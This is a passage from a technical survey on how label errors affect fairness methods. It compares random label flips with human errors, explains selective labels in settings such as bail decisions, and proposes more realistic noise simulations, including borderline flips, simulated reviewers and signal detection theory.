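Loss correction and peer loss, the two methods in the table that the earlier sections applied to fairness, both did noticeably better on CIFAR-10 with errors that did not depend on the image than with human errors. Wei and colleagues explain that people mislabel misleading images, and that networks memorise such errors more easily. If a truck looks like a car, for example, the network can learn the wrong label from its appearance. The gap nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, so the size of the gap depends on the task.

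CIFAR has no group attribute, so these results concern accuracy only. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tested how structured errors affect fairness by shrinking the outlines drawn around half of the women's faces in a set of celebrity photographs. Ordinary training left a gap of 5.5 points between men and women on clean labels. Two methods designed for random label noise left gaps of 5.8 and 6.6, and fairness penalties left gaps of 5.6 to 5.8. A method that learned each group's drawing style separately and then used the men's style for everyone reduced the gap to 0.5, but it needed to know which group had the better labels.

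### Outcomes that nobody sees

Random flips can only model errors in labels that exist, and often the outcome is recorded only for people who received one of the two decisions, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a court learns whether released defendants commit new crimes, but not what detained defendants would have done. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) defines the recorded outcome as 0 or 1 if the decision is yes, and as missing otherwise. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and financial auditing. Fawkes and colleagues found selection bias, a broader category that includes selective labels, in 85% of the realistic fairness benchmarks they examined.

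Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge who sees them in court releases 60. Twelve of the 60, or 20%, are rearrested. The judge may have detained the other 40 because of something the file does not record, so their rearrest rate if released could be anything from 0 to 100%. If all 100 had been released, between 12% and 52% would have been rearrested.

Applying the 20% rate to everyone assumes that, among people with the same file, release is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under these assumptions. When the judge sees more than the file, the paper gives only a range, and only for a specific choice of loss functions.

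*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes how randomly assigning cases to judges can narrow the range. Suppose the strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 are rearrested, while a more lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 20 are rearrested. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the 20 extra releases led to 8 extra rearrests. That is a rate of 40%, twice the 20% rate among those the strict judge released.

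Training only on accepted people can also hide a model's mistakes. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the deployed model accepts only people with one value of a feature, and all of them have positive outcomes. The training data then contain no negative outcomes, however many there are among the people the model refused.

Judges may also care about more than the recorded outcome, which *Man and machine* calls the omitted payoff problem. A judge who detains someone at low risk of rearrest may expect that person to miss the court date. A comparison with rearrest labels counts such decisions as errors, which can make a judge with different aims look careless.

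### Why the demonstrations were not human

Memarrast and colleagues flipped labels and group records "to emulate human decision-making", but a fair classifier trained on the flipped data made the decisions. Such a classifier learns from thousands of labels, so random flips partly cancel out in training. On Adult, flipping 20% of the labels and sex records raised the post-processing method's error by only 1.4 points when it trained on the whole training half. By contrast, a human reviewer who erred at random on a fifth of cases would reverse a fifth of the decisions.

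The classifier also gives the same answer to people with the same file, except where post-processing randomises the decision. It has no information beyond the file. Every person in the benchmark has a known outcome, so selective labels cannot arise. All 50 references for a dataset came from one method with one fairness goal, whereas human reviewers would differ in how they weigh accuracy against fairness.

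### What random flips are good for

Random flips are easier to experiment with than human errors because the experimenter knows every true label, can set the flip rate to 5% or 30%, and can draw new flips as often as needed. Human labels usually come with a single error rate that the experimenter did not choose and often does not know.

Random flips also provide a rough lower bound on difficulty. A learner that fails when errors are unrelated to the features will probably do no better when the errors follow a pattern it can learn. Most of the CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern, but ELR did slightly better with human labels, so the bound does not always hold.

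For fairness constraints, the bound can fail completely. An equal opportunity constraint still works when the only errors mislabel the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives, but uniform flips break it if base rates differ between groups. Structured errors can therefore be easier to handle than random ones, so a test of a constraint should use the kind of error its users expect.

### Closer stand-ins

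One improvement is to make errors more likely for borderline cases. *FairSelect* (2026) does this in artificial data modelled on a clinical task, predicting which glaucoma patients will need an intervention, by distorting labels near the classification boundary. On Adult, an experimenter could estimate each person's probability η of high income from the clean data and flip the label with probability

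γ = k(1 − |2η − 1|).

A person with η = 0.5 then has a flip rate of k, and a person with η = 0.1 or 0.9 has a flip rate of k/5. Men's incomes are harder to predict than women's, so men's labels would flip more often even without an explicit rule about sex.

With borderline flips alone, as with uniform flips, a person's recorded probability stays on the same side of one half as η whenever γ is below one half. With enough data, a flexible learner would therefore reach the same decisions as with clean labels. To imitate misleading cases, the experimenter must also include some people whom most reviewers misjudge, for example by giving high earners in one occupation a flip rate of 70%.

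Another improvement is to simulate several reviewers. Reviewer r could approve person i when

η_i + s_i + b_r + e_ri > ½,

where s_i is an error that all reviewers share about that person, b_r is the reviewer's leniency, and e_ri is a lapse drawn anew for each decision. Letting b_r differ between men and women adds a personal bias. If each of the 50 inner splits had its own reviewer, the references would vary for the reasons that human decisions vary. The experimenter could then raise s_i, b_r or e_ri separately to find out which kind of error the learner handles worst.

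Real decisions can supply realistic values for these settings. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) recommends signal detection theory, a method from psychology, for finding bias in human labels when the truth is known. It separates how well a reviewer tells cases apart from how much evidence the reviewer demands before saying yes. If z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, the two quantities are

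ability = z(TPR) − z(FPR), strictness = −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)].

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of qualified and 30% of unqualified men, but 60% of qualified and 13% of unqualified women. The reviewer's ability is about 1.4 for both sexes, while strictness is −0.16 for men and 0.44 for women. The reviewer therefore distinguishes qualified from unqualified applicants about equally well in both groups but demands more evidence from women.

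Researchers can also base the noise on real errors. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), a survey, proposes having people label about 4% of a clean dataset under time pressure and using their mistakes to model the noise for the rest. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) instead mixed real errors into clean data. They searched the web for images, had three to five people check each label, and replaced between 0% and 80% of the original training images with wrongly labelled ones. As with random flips, this design lets researchers control the error rate, but it uses mistakes that actually occurred.

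The most direct test uses people for whom both a human decision and the outcome are known. Adriaensen and colleagues used 856 such student records, and no outcomes are missing because the annotators' predictions did not affect who sat the exam. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) trained fairness methods on those predictions and averaged five runs. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the predictions but more accurate when scored against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the predictions did worse on the exam results, so an analyst with only the human labels would have chosen the wrong method.

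Adriaensen and colleagues come closest to comparing artificial and human errors in a fairness test. When the labels had artificial bias at a known rate, their method nearly matched a network trained on clean labels. It fell further short on the student data, and they suggest this was probably because the annotators had other biases that the program left out. The two tests used different data, so human errors may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

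The student data are also a narrow test. Priming the annotators against boys fixed the direction of the bias in advance. With five-fold cross-validation, each test fold contains about 171 students, and only about 13 girls and 16 boys among them failed the exam. One changed decision among those girls changes the girls' false positive rate by more than 7 percentage points. Defrance and colleagues note that such datasets are rare and often small.
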